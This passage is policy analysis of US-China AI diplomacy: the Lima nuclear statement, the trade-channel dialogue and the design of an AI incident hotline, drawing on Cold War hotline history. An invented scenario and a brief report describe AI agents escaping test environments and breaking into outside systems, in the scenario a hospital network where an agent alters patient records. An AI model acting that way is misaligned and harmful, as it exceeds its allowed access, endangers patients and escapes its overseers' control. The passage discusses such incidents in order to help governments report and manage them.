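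But the Lima statement is narrower than the United States' own 2022 nuclear policy, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision on nuclear use as well as carrying it out. The Lima statement covers only the decision. Software could classify the radar signal, estimate the size of the attack and recommend a response without breaching it, as long as a person then decided. The simulations and the evidence on automation bias suggest that most of the danger may lie in those earlier steps. The statement also includes no way to check whether either country complies, and the presidents did not arrange any talks to work out what it meant.

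Biden left office two months later, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by what he said in Lima. The American position also rests on a law Congress passed in December 2024, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

### The gap in 2025

The two governments held no known official talks on AI in 2025. In April they raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. In July each published an AI plan, and the plans had little in common. The Trump administration sought American dominance of the technology, while China proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation.

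However, the channel that would later take up AI began that year. Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in Geneva in May 2025 to stop the tariff war, and they kept meeting in other cities. Their work led to the truce that Trump and Xi settled in South Korea that October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States would take 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, and China would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain. In South Korea, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries might cooperate, along with money laundering and infectious disease. This does not seem to have led to anything before the following spring.

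### Beijing, May 2026

A new model from the American company Anthropic probably revived the subject. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model, Mythos, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Banks and other companies rushed to repair their systems. During Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

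Bessent did not believe the two countries would be having the discussion if China were ahead, and he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. He also expected to put American practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials would hardly describe the purpose of the talks this way, and they would have less reason to come if they thought they were there to adopt American rules.

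The protocol seems to have made little progress over the summer, as Bessent was still describing it in September as something for the future. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports him saying that later discussions could cover protocols for AI agents that no one can control, and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This goes beyond what he announced in May but is less definite.

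The summit's main written results were about the wider relationship. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi has used ever since. They also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the Board of Trade appears to be for "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude AI, advanced chips and military technology. Specialists in a forum run from Stanford University, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, saying the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework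 for bilateral strategic dialogue".

### New York, September 20, 2026

Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met in New York four days before the presidents were due to meet at the White House. Most of the agenda covered trade, including matching tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the truce. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US proposed the alert system they discussed. Bessent sounds pleased with the result in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

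China's commerce ministry later called the session the first dialogue on AI. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that He and Bessent held it as heads of their delegations. Neither government appears to have named any technical experts who took part.

The number of rounds held so far depends on how they are counted. Counting from 2023, Geneva was the first and New York the second. The commerce ministry's "first dialogue" is correct for the trade mechanism, which did not exist in 2024. After the Washington summit, The Express Tribune wrote that the "first talks" would be in November, so New York might not count at all. The count matters mainly because it shows how little the new dialogue has taken from earlier talks. Officials could start from the Geneva notes and the Lima statement if they regard the dialogue as a continuation of Geneva, but they may have to establish the same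 points again if they think it began in September 2026.

### The Washington texts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. Before the two governments published their results, Greer said there had been no specific new developments on AI. Late on September 25, the White House released a fact sheet announcing an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China published its own version the next day. Greer may have meant that nothing had been added to what he and his colleagues had discussed in New York, or the presidents' staffs may have settled the wording late. Either way, Greer, a senior American negotiator, apparently did not consider these measures a major part of the summit. CBS News also reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

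The two texts are so similar that the drafters of one had probably seen the other. The table takes its wording for both from the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
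| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference over the name is the only one that looks deliberate. The White House said that both sides had adopted "super intelligence", but Chinese officials have not used the term in their own statements. On September 28 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to continue exchanges through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". China had used the same name for the talks agreed at Woodside, so Beijing may see the new dialogue as a revival of the old one. In the Chinese account of the November meeting in Shenzhen, which Xiong edited, Trump calls for cooperation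 on "super intelligence" and Xi speaks of AI. Perhaps the Chinese agreed only that Trump could use his own term. Using two names does no harm as long as everyone knows that they refer to the same thing, but if the governments can't agree on whether they adopted a term, that is a bad sign for harder definitions.

The dates are closer than they seem. An October meeting would have fit only the American wording, and a December meeting would fit neither. China's wording is slightly firmer. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests both governments counted the New York session as the first.

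The omissions in both texts are more important. Both provide for one further exchange but do not say how often the dialogue should meet after that, who leads it, whether military officers attend, or what counts as an incident. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but listed this separately from AI.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an important pathway toward AI that benefits everyone, and said China wanted the UN to have a central role in governing the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The two countries could still exchange information about accidents, but their disagreement makes the dialogue unlikely to lead to a wider agreement, at least under this administration.

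### What Bessent promised in November

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also confirmed the plan for an incident channel.

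Testing is probably the easiest of these to begin with. Officials could describe how they check whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without handing over the model or the test questions. Being too specific is risky, since a detailed test for dangerous knowledge can contain some of that knowledge. But before reaching that level of detail, they could discuss which dangers each country tests for and who decides whether a result is bad enough to delay a release. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing from the Chinese side of the discussion in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, similarly proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

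*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue Bessent offered involves no commitment to slow AI development. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The offer was therefore to make accidents less likely while both countries kept competing. For anyone who thinks the main danger comes from the speed of development, this leaves out the most important subject, but that omission is probably why both governments could accept the offer.

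Chinese expectations were more detailed. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a list of possible topics for the November round, available in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The topics included how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk and which behavior means that a model is seriously out of control. The account also called for firm rules on reporting incidents, for AI governance to be part of the broader US-China relationship, and for more countries to be heard. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. Such accounts often reflect official thinking, but this list was not an official agenda. Its emphasis on definitions seems right, because officials cannot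 usefully compare test results if they disagree about what counts as dangerous.

### Shenzhen, and the missing November exchange

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour. The two leaders also had to cover farm exports, Iran, oil shipments and Taiwan, so they can't have spent long on AI.

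Afterward Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told the other APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control the technology. The two views are compatible if guardrails are arranged between two governments and regulation is imposed by an international body, but Trump did not explain what he had in mind.

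Bessent's account the next day was much more definite. He said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him first as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then as limiting this to major military actions. The difference is large in practice. The broader version would cover ship defenses that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which several navies have used for decades, while the narrower one probably would not. It is more plausible that both presidents would accept the narrower version.

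With this statement there are now four descriptions of human control from the two governments.

| Date | Who described it | What humans should control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint position of Biden and Xi |
| November 10, 2026 | Bessent | AI in general | A subject for exchanging practices |
| November 19, 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese account | AI in general | Something the two countries should ensure |
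| November 20, 2026 | Bessent | Major military operations that use AI | An agreement between Trump and Xi, by his account |

Only the statement from Lima appears in both governments' official accounts. The Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, would cover much more, including conventional operations and presumably any nuclear attack. But no joint text of it seems to be public. According to Xiong, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They could write the understanding into that plan, although there is no sign yet that the plan will cover AI.

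It is not clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still due on November 17, and Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month on November 24. No announcement that it happened has been found, which is some evidence that it did not, because China's commerce ministry has publicized comparable meetings quickly. When the Board of Trade met for the first time by video on November 13, the ministry announced it within a week. But officials may have met quietly at the end of the month. Bessent had also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments could decide to count that conversation as the exchange.

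The next opportunity is the presidents' expected meeting at the G20 summit in December. The known agenda is mostly trade. The presidents have to complete the tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what happens to the truce, which runs until January 10, 2027. There appears to be no public plan for AI. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result would probably have to come from the presidents' own meeting.

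In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also agreed to a declaration promising dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. If officials from the three countries do meet, they might also discuss AI in warning systems, and they would be better placed to do so than trade negotiators.

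### What the trade channel gains and loses

The biggest advantage of the trade channel is that officials meet regularly. Bessent and He's teams held eight rounds from May 2025 to September 2026, or about one every two months. The separate AI dialogue that Biden and Xi created took six months to hold its first round and never held a second. Both governments also have strong economic reasons to continue the trade talks, so AI can stay on the agenda even when neither side has much to say about it. A dialogue devoted to AI would have to justify each meeting by its results, which is difficult early on, when officials are mostly learning what the other side means.

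The Treasury also has more to do with AI than its name suggests. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the department worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair vulnerabilities in their systems, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. The US government was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawder. A cyberattack on banks is one of the more likely AI incidents, and it would harm both the Chinese and American economies. Finance officials in both countries understand how quickly a loss of confidence can spread, and they have experience calling one another during financial panics.

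But the channel has little time for AI. In New York, AI shared the agenda with tariffs, two new boards and the truce, and the Chinese side's remark about time suggests that AI got whatever time was left. In Geneva, the delegations spent their whole meeting on AI and brought officials who worked on technology. Bessent and He could solve this problem fairly easily by opening each session and letting specialists continue separately, but neither government has said that it will do this.

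It is also hard to tell who in the Chinese government is responsible for the dialogue. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Ten days earlier, another ministry spokesman had welcomed the dialogue in general terms. The foreign ministry ran the Geneva round and handles arms control. If the commerce ministry and He's office are now in charge of the subject, they may have little reason to involve the foreign ministry's diplomats.

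On the American side, Bessent does not control chip restrictions, the subject China most wants to discuss. When a reporter asked him in May about approvals for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, he said he knew nothing about them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. In November he played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. His lack of control could protect the AI talks, because he can truthfully say he cannot offer chips in return for a safety measure. Chinese negotiators may not be convinced, since he speaks for a president who could overrule both the Treasury and Commerce departments.

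Military AI is the hardest topic to fit into this arrangement. Bessent can report what the presidents said about military operations, but officers from both countries would have to work out what it requires of a missile crew or an air-defense commander. The military crisis talks that the governments agreed to speed up in September are a more obvious place for that than a meeting about tariffs.

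## How would an AI incident channel work, and would anyone answer it?

An AI incident channel is meant for the hours when one government knows that an accident has happened and the other can see only its effects. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a distrustful government could easily mistake an AI system's error for an attack, and might have little time to find out otherwise. The United States and China have agreed to set up such a channel but have published almost nothing about how it would work. A line between two capitals is fairly easy to build, but getting someone to answer it is harder, and China has a poor record of answering.

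### What the two governments have to settle

Officials need to know which incidents justify using the channel. The most detailed proposal described here, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It defines an incident as a single event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include thieves spreading a stolen advanced model around the world. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and attacks clearly carried out by a state.

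This definition depends on the size of the harm, which probably sets the bar too high to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent gets into a foreign power company's network and changes nothing. There is no emergency, but the engineers who find it may think another country is preparing for war. The two governments could therefore widen the definition to include any AI accident that the other side might mistake for an attack.

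According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American proposal in September covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. In November Bessent described warnings by each government about its own models. Such warnings would leave out models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, the Chinese government may know no more about the attack than the American government does.

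The company that runs a model will often be the first to know about an accident. It should report the accident to an office that speaks for its own government rather than directly to a foreign government, which could not tell whether the company's message was official. It is not obvious in either country which office that is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in overseeing advanced AI, none of which is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China, and describes a parallel problem on the Chinese side.

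Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The foreign ministry's arms-control department has already co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain. Both pairings are sensible, but Bessent and He Lifeng now run the US-China dialogue, and neither has an obvious duty office for accidents in computer networks.

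Each side also needs duty officers around the clock, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington and officials in one capital are usually off work when those in the other are working. The duty officers need permission to wake both an engineer who can understand the message and an official who can act on it. These are rarely the same person, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", since companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to respond.

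A fixed form for incident messages would save time and prevent some mistakes. It could have boxes for when the incident began, which systems it has reached, whether anyone has stopped it, and what the recipient should do now. Officers should be able to write "unknown" in any box, or they will delay the message until they have the answer. Each side could write in its own language and leave translation to the recipient, but they would need to agree beforehand on the meaning of words such as "contained", which an officer might use both for a model that has stopped acting and for one that cannot act again.

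This form is only for warnings. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal incident reporting from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. The two governments could exchange safety knowledge at ordinary meetings, which don't require decisions within an hour.

The recipient has to be sure the message is real. AI can now imitate a known official's voice, so a phone call alone is weak proof of who is calling. A dedicated encrypted link, prearranged codes and a second route for calling back would help. The link should not depend on networks that an AI accident might disable.

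A voluntary channel can set time targets but cannot impose deadlines. Officers might aim to acknowledge every message within 15 minutes and send a first warning within an hour of learning about an accident. The sender would withhold the model's weights (its trained parameters), its code, and details of software flaws still unrepaired elsewhere. Both sides would also have to agree that a warning is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish it without notifying the other first. They cannot stop intelligence agencies from reading the messages, so the safest protection is to limit the reporting form to little beyond what the recipient needs.

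Little about how the channel would work has been settled publicly. Both governments have said it will connect them and deal with AI incidents. Bessent has promised quick warnings about serious incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date or details of how officials would handle an alert. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that in early October, a week after the White House announced the agreement, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process. The two sides had probably accepted the idea and left the procedure for later. In November, Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks, but the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel.

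Officials may have agreed on more in private. They should keep authentication codes secret but publish the definition of an incident, so that companies know what to report.

### What Washington and Moscow learned

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a courier to take its messages to the telegraph office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador recalling that the staff could only pray the courier would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The 1963 hotline replaced this with a direct, encrypted teletype circuit. Each government wrote in its own language, which left no doubt about what the sender had said. The designers chose writing over speech partly because a leader on the telephone might answer too quickly or mishear an interpreter. Operators tested the link every hour with harmless texts.

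The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. Soviet ships were nearby and could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. This was close to the ideal use of such a line because the message was short, Soviet forces could check it by watching the aircraft, and it arrived while it could still affect what they did.

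The line was less useful when the facts were not in dispute. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter sent a protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter did not believe. The equipment worked, but the invasion was deliberate, so there was no mistake to correct.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on when to use the hotline. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement, each would notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained event involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They would do the same if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The agreement is a good model for defining an AI incident because it covers events that one side cannot explain. Ruhl proposes an AI version, which could include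 notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. The US government would find notice of training runs much harder to accept, since it would reveal to a competitor what American companies were building.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, handle routine messages. The American center is in the State Department and the Soviet, later Russian, one is in the defense ministry. Officers staff both centers day and night and exchange notices in agreed formats, for example about planned missile launches. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Because the officers exchange messages so often, they know the format, the equipment and the people at the other end. Elmgren and Koh note that a State Department official directs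 the American center, with a senior military officer as deputy. They suggest a similar AI center with a deputy from CAISI, which would put diplomatic and technical knowledge in one office.

A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, through diplomatic channels rather than the centers, but the notice never reached the crews. An AI warning would fail in the same way if it went to a foreign ministry and took a day to reach the affected hospital.

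In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. They agreed to connect the two countries' computer emergency teams, send cyber notices through the risk reduction centers, and set up a voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. On October 31, 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the risk reduction center to warn Russia against interfering. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal.

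By that time, Russian intelligence had already stolen and released Democratic Party emails. American officials later debated whether the message had discouraged attacks on the voting itself, but it is impossible to tell. The channel's designers meant it for incidents that either side might misunderstand, but the administration used it to make an accusation. That was reasonable in an emergency, since the message arrived and clearly came from the US government. But if most messages on an AI line were accusations, the officials receiving them would soon treat every message as one.

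### When Beijing does not pick up

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on it after two crises. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from Bill Clinton until a week later. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

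The two defense ministries added their own connection, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Elmgren and Koh say a call requires 48 hours' notice, so the link is better suited to planned conversations than to emergencies. It did help in 2020, when the US military learned that Chinese commanders feared an attack before the American election. Ruhl reports that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

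China had never formally suspended the link, but let it go unused during the crisis over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call soon after the shootdown. China's defense ministry declined, and later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for one.

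There are several possible reasons for this behavior. A Chinese official may not want to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position, and the leadership may be waiting for an accurate report from its own forces. Chinese governments also seem to withhold contact when they think the other side has behaved badly, whereas American officials tend to think contact matters most in a crisis. In 2023, any conversation would also have begun with an embarrassing question about the balloon.

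These explanations lead to different predictions about an AI incident channel. If the problem is slow decision-making, a duty officer with permission to acknowledge messages and pass them on would solve much of it, but if silence is a punishment, better procedures will not help during a dispute over Taiwan. The 2020 call suggests that China will talk when it is worried and wants information. China would therefore probably read a prompt private warning about an accident in a Chinese hospital. It might be less willing to answer questions about a Chinese model in an American hospital, especially if the accusation had already appeared on television.

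Military contacts are often the first that China cuts, which is a good argument for putting the AI line in civilian agencies, as Elmgren and Koh recommend. But some AI accidents will involve weapons. Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the Chinese navy would have to decide quickly whether it was dangerous. A civilian regulator would be little use then. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing military channels for such accidents.

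CBS News reports that the two governments promised in September 2026 to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Ending the 48-hour rule, or connecting the commanders whose ships and aircraft meet each other, would be a real improvement, but the governments do not seem to have published a plan for either. They should also decide which line to use when nobody yet knows whether a misbehaving system is civilian or military. The simplest answer is to use both lines and give the two messages the same reference number.

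### An invented accident, hour by hour

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that models being tested had broken into real outside systems. The following invented case involves two countries that distrust each other.

At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday in December, engineers at a company in California notice that an AI agent has left its test environment. The agent is inside the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in southwestern China. It is 5 p.m. in Washington and 6 a.m. on Wednesday in Chengdu and Beijing. The company calls the US government at once. An hour after the discovery, a duty officer sends the first notice.

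> **Hour 1, 07:00 Beijing time.** This is our first report of an AI accident. A private American company reports that an AI agent under test has entered the network of a hospital in Chengdu, probably at about 05:10. The company says this was unintended. The agent is still active, and we do not know whether it has changed patient records. We advise the hospital to cut off outside connections and check medicine doses by hand. Please acknowledge this message. We will send the next report by 09:00.

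The most important sentence is the advice to the hospital, because it could prevent an injury. The officer reports what the company has said but does not deny that the US government was involved, because nobody could check that with every agency in an hour. A denial that later proved wrong would do more damage than a cautious sentence. The notice omits the names of the company and the model, which the hospital does not need yet.

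If the United States sends nothing at hour 1, Chinese officials should not conclude much, because the American company may not have noticed the accident. But Chinese officials may already know about it, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave companies up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives were in danger. If the Chinese hospital and the American company each used all the time allowed, Beijing could know about the intrusion long before Washington did.

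A short message at 09:00 reports that the company has stopped the agent. By hour 6, when it is noon in China and 11 p.m. in Washington, the notice can include facts for the hospital to check.

> **Hour 6, 12:00 Beijing time.** The company stopped the agent at 08:40. Its logs show that the agent opened the laboratory system and changed 212 test results. We have attached a list of them with the original values. The agent entered at 04:50, not 05:10 as we first reported. We have found no copy of it in the hospital's network, but the search is not complete. The company's engineers are ready to speak to the hospital's technical staff now.

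The list of changed results protects patients and is the best evidence that the message is honest. The hospital can compare it with its own records within minutes, and an attacker would be reluctant to send it because it would help the victim undo the damage. Correcting the time openly also matters, because if the officer changed it quietly, Chinese investigators would notice and wonder what else had changed.

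American silence at hour 6 would look much worse. By then, investigators in Chengdu would probably have traced the intrusion to American computers. They would know that the operator had had hours to notice it and that a warning line existed. They might suspect an intelligence operation whose planners were waiting to see whether anyone had discovered it. If the Chinese side did not acknowledge a warning, the American officer would not know whether the hospital had checked its medicine doses, and should try the embassy and the computer emergency team.

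> **Hour 24, 06:00 Beijing time on Thursday.** The company had wrongly connected its test environment to the internet and has suspended all similar tests. The agent copied the records of 3,100 patients to a server in the United States. The company has locked that server and will delete the records once you have the evidence you need. We have attached complete logs of the agent's actions inside the hospital and the text of a public statement we plan to make at 20:00. We will send a final report within 30 days.

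Advance notice of the public statement gives Chinese officials time to prepare their own, so they don't first hear of the American one from journalists. If the Americans have still sent no message by this point, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe. Employees may have talked, patients may have complained, and Chinese officials would be under pressure to say something. Moscow was similarly silent in April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident, and foreign governments remembered the delay for years.

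The reverse case would be at least as dangerous. In 2024, American agencies said Chinese state hackers had hidden in US infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a conflict. China denied it. If a Chinese company's AI agent turned up in an Ohio hospital's computers, many American officials would think of those hackers first.

Some invented numbers show how a channel changes the meaning of silence. Suppose that before any message, Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If the United States reports 60% of accidents within six hours, and sends a false accident notice after 5% of deliberate attacks, Bayes' rule gives the probability after six hours of silence:

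P(deliberate | silence) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50

The next table compares this with two other cases.

| Accidents reported within six hours | Attacks followed by a false notice | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 89% |
| 60% | 50% | 26% | 35% |

With no channel, the officials would learn nothing from silence, and their estimate would stay at 30%. A good channel makes a notice reassuring, but it also makes silence more suspicious. In the second row, the United States has almost always reported its accidents, so an accident that goes unreported because the company failed to detect it looks very much like an attack. A better record of reporting could therefore make an undetected accident more dangerous.

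The remedy is to let the recipient ask questions. An officer in Beijing should be able to write that an unknown program in Chengdu appears to come from California, and get a reply within minutes that Washington doesn't know yet and is checking. Bessent has described a line for alerts, but it is unclear whether it would also carry questions. If not, the two governments should add that capability before the line goes into service.

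### Would the channel do harm?

Critics can reasonably worry that leaders might announce a hotline, believe they had dealt with the danger, and spend less on preventing accidents. A channel cannot keep an AI agent out of a hospital's systems, or warn anyone about an accident that no one has noticed. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but they argue that waiting for these to mature could take too long. They are probably right, since some warnings are better than none. But a government that announces a channel should also say what its companies must report to it and how soon.

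A warning also reveals weakness. Chinese officials would learn from the Chengdu notices that an American company had lost control of an agent capable of getting into a hospital's systems. That is useful to a rival that also wants the best commercial models, a goal that CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes to both countries. The hospital warning would reveal little, because the victim can already see most of this. The decision to warn is harder if criminals steal the weights of a leading American model. A warning might help China defend itself, but it would also alert Chinese intelligence that there was a copy to look for. The US government might well stay silent, and the two sides should probably leave thefts out of the first version of the channel.

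The recipient might also use a warning to embarrass the sender. Brown reports that Bessent, the American official in charge of the channel, told Axios that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped China realize how powerful the technology was. Bessent did not learn this through the channel, which was not in service, but he was discussing a Chinese failure in public while asking China to report such failures. Chinese officials may fear that he would do the same with their warnings. The channel would be more likely to succeed if he promised not to publicize anything China sends.

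The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the channel deliberately. It could attack a hospital, call the attack an accident and offer to help, then use the conversation to learn what the victim had discovered. In the last row of the table, half of all attacks come with a false notice. A notice then barely changes the recipient's estimate, so the channel would be almost worthless. However, the sender of a false notice has to supply logs that match what the victim can see in its own network, and a government caught sending one would lose the ability to explain a real accident later. Recipients should verify every notice and keep defending their systems while they do so.

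Some Americans object for a different reason. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels, which would not restrict American developers, but warns that talks could drift toward enforceable limits. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the convention banning biological weapons also began with talks. The risk seems small for a line that only carries warnings, and Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty. People who want limits complain instead that a voluntary line requires almost nothing of anyone.

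*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a blog post from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, responds to doubts about hotlines by arguing that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis. The history of earlier lines mostly supports this. The Moscow hotline had hourly tests and the risk reduction centers handled thousands of routine notices about missiles, but the Defense Telephone Link had no such regular use.

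Other proposals would build the habit in different ways. Xiao would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which could begin almost immediately and later become a formal crisis line. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency messages. Godek and Elmgren want a standing dialogue in which officials agree on definitions and review each incident afterward. They base it on the talks on safety at sea that the two countries' militaries have held since 1998. Such reviews would be especially useful because officials could learn how the other side had understood a message and change the form accordingly.

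Regular contact does not guarantee a reply, though. China canceled a meeting of those same maritime talks in August 2022, after more than 20 years of practice. Duty officers who know each other well will still stay silent if their leaders tell them to. But practice can remove the other causes of silence, such as an empty desk, a missing interpreter or an officer who is afraid to reply without permission. The two governments could find out how common these problems are by sending a few unannounced test messages, some at 3 a.m. in the receiving capital.

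## What is left of US-Russia dialogue, and does it cover AI?

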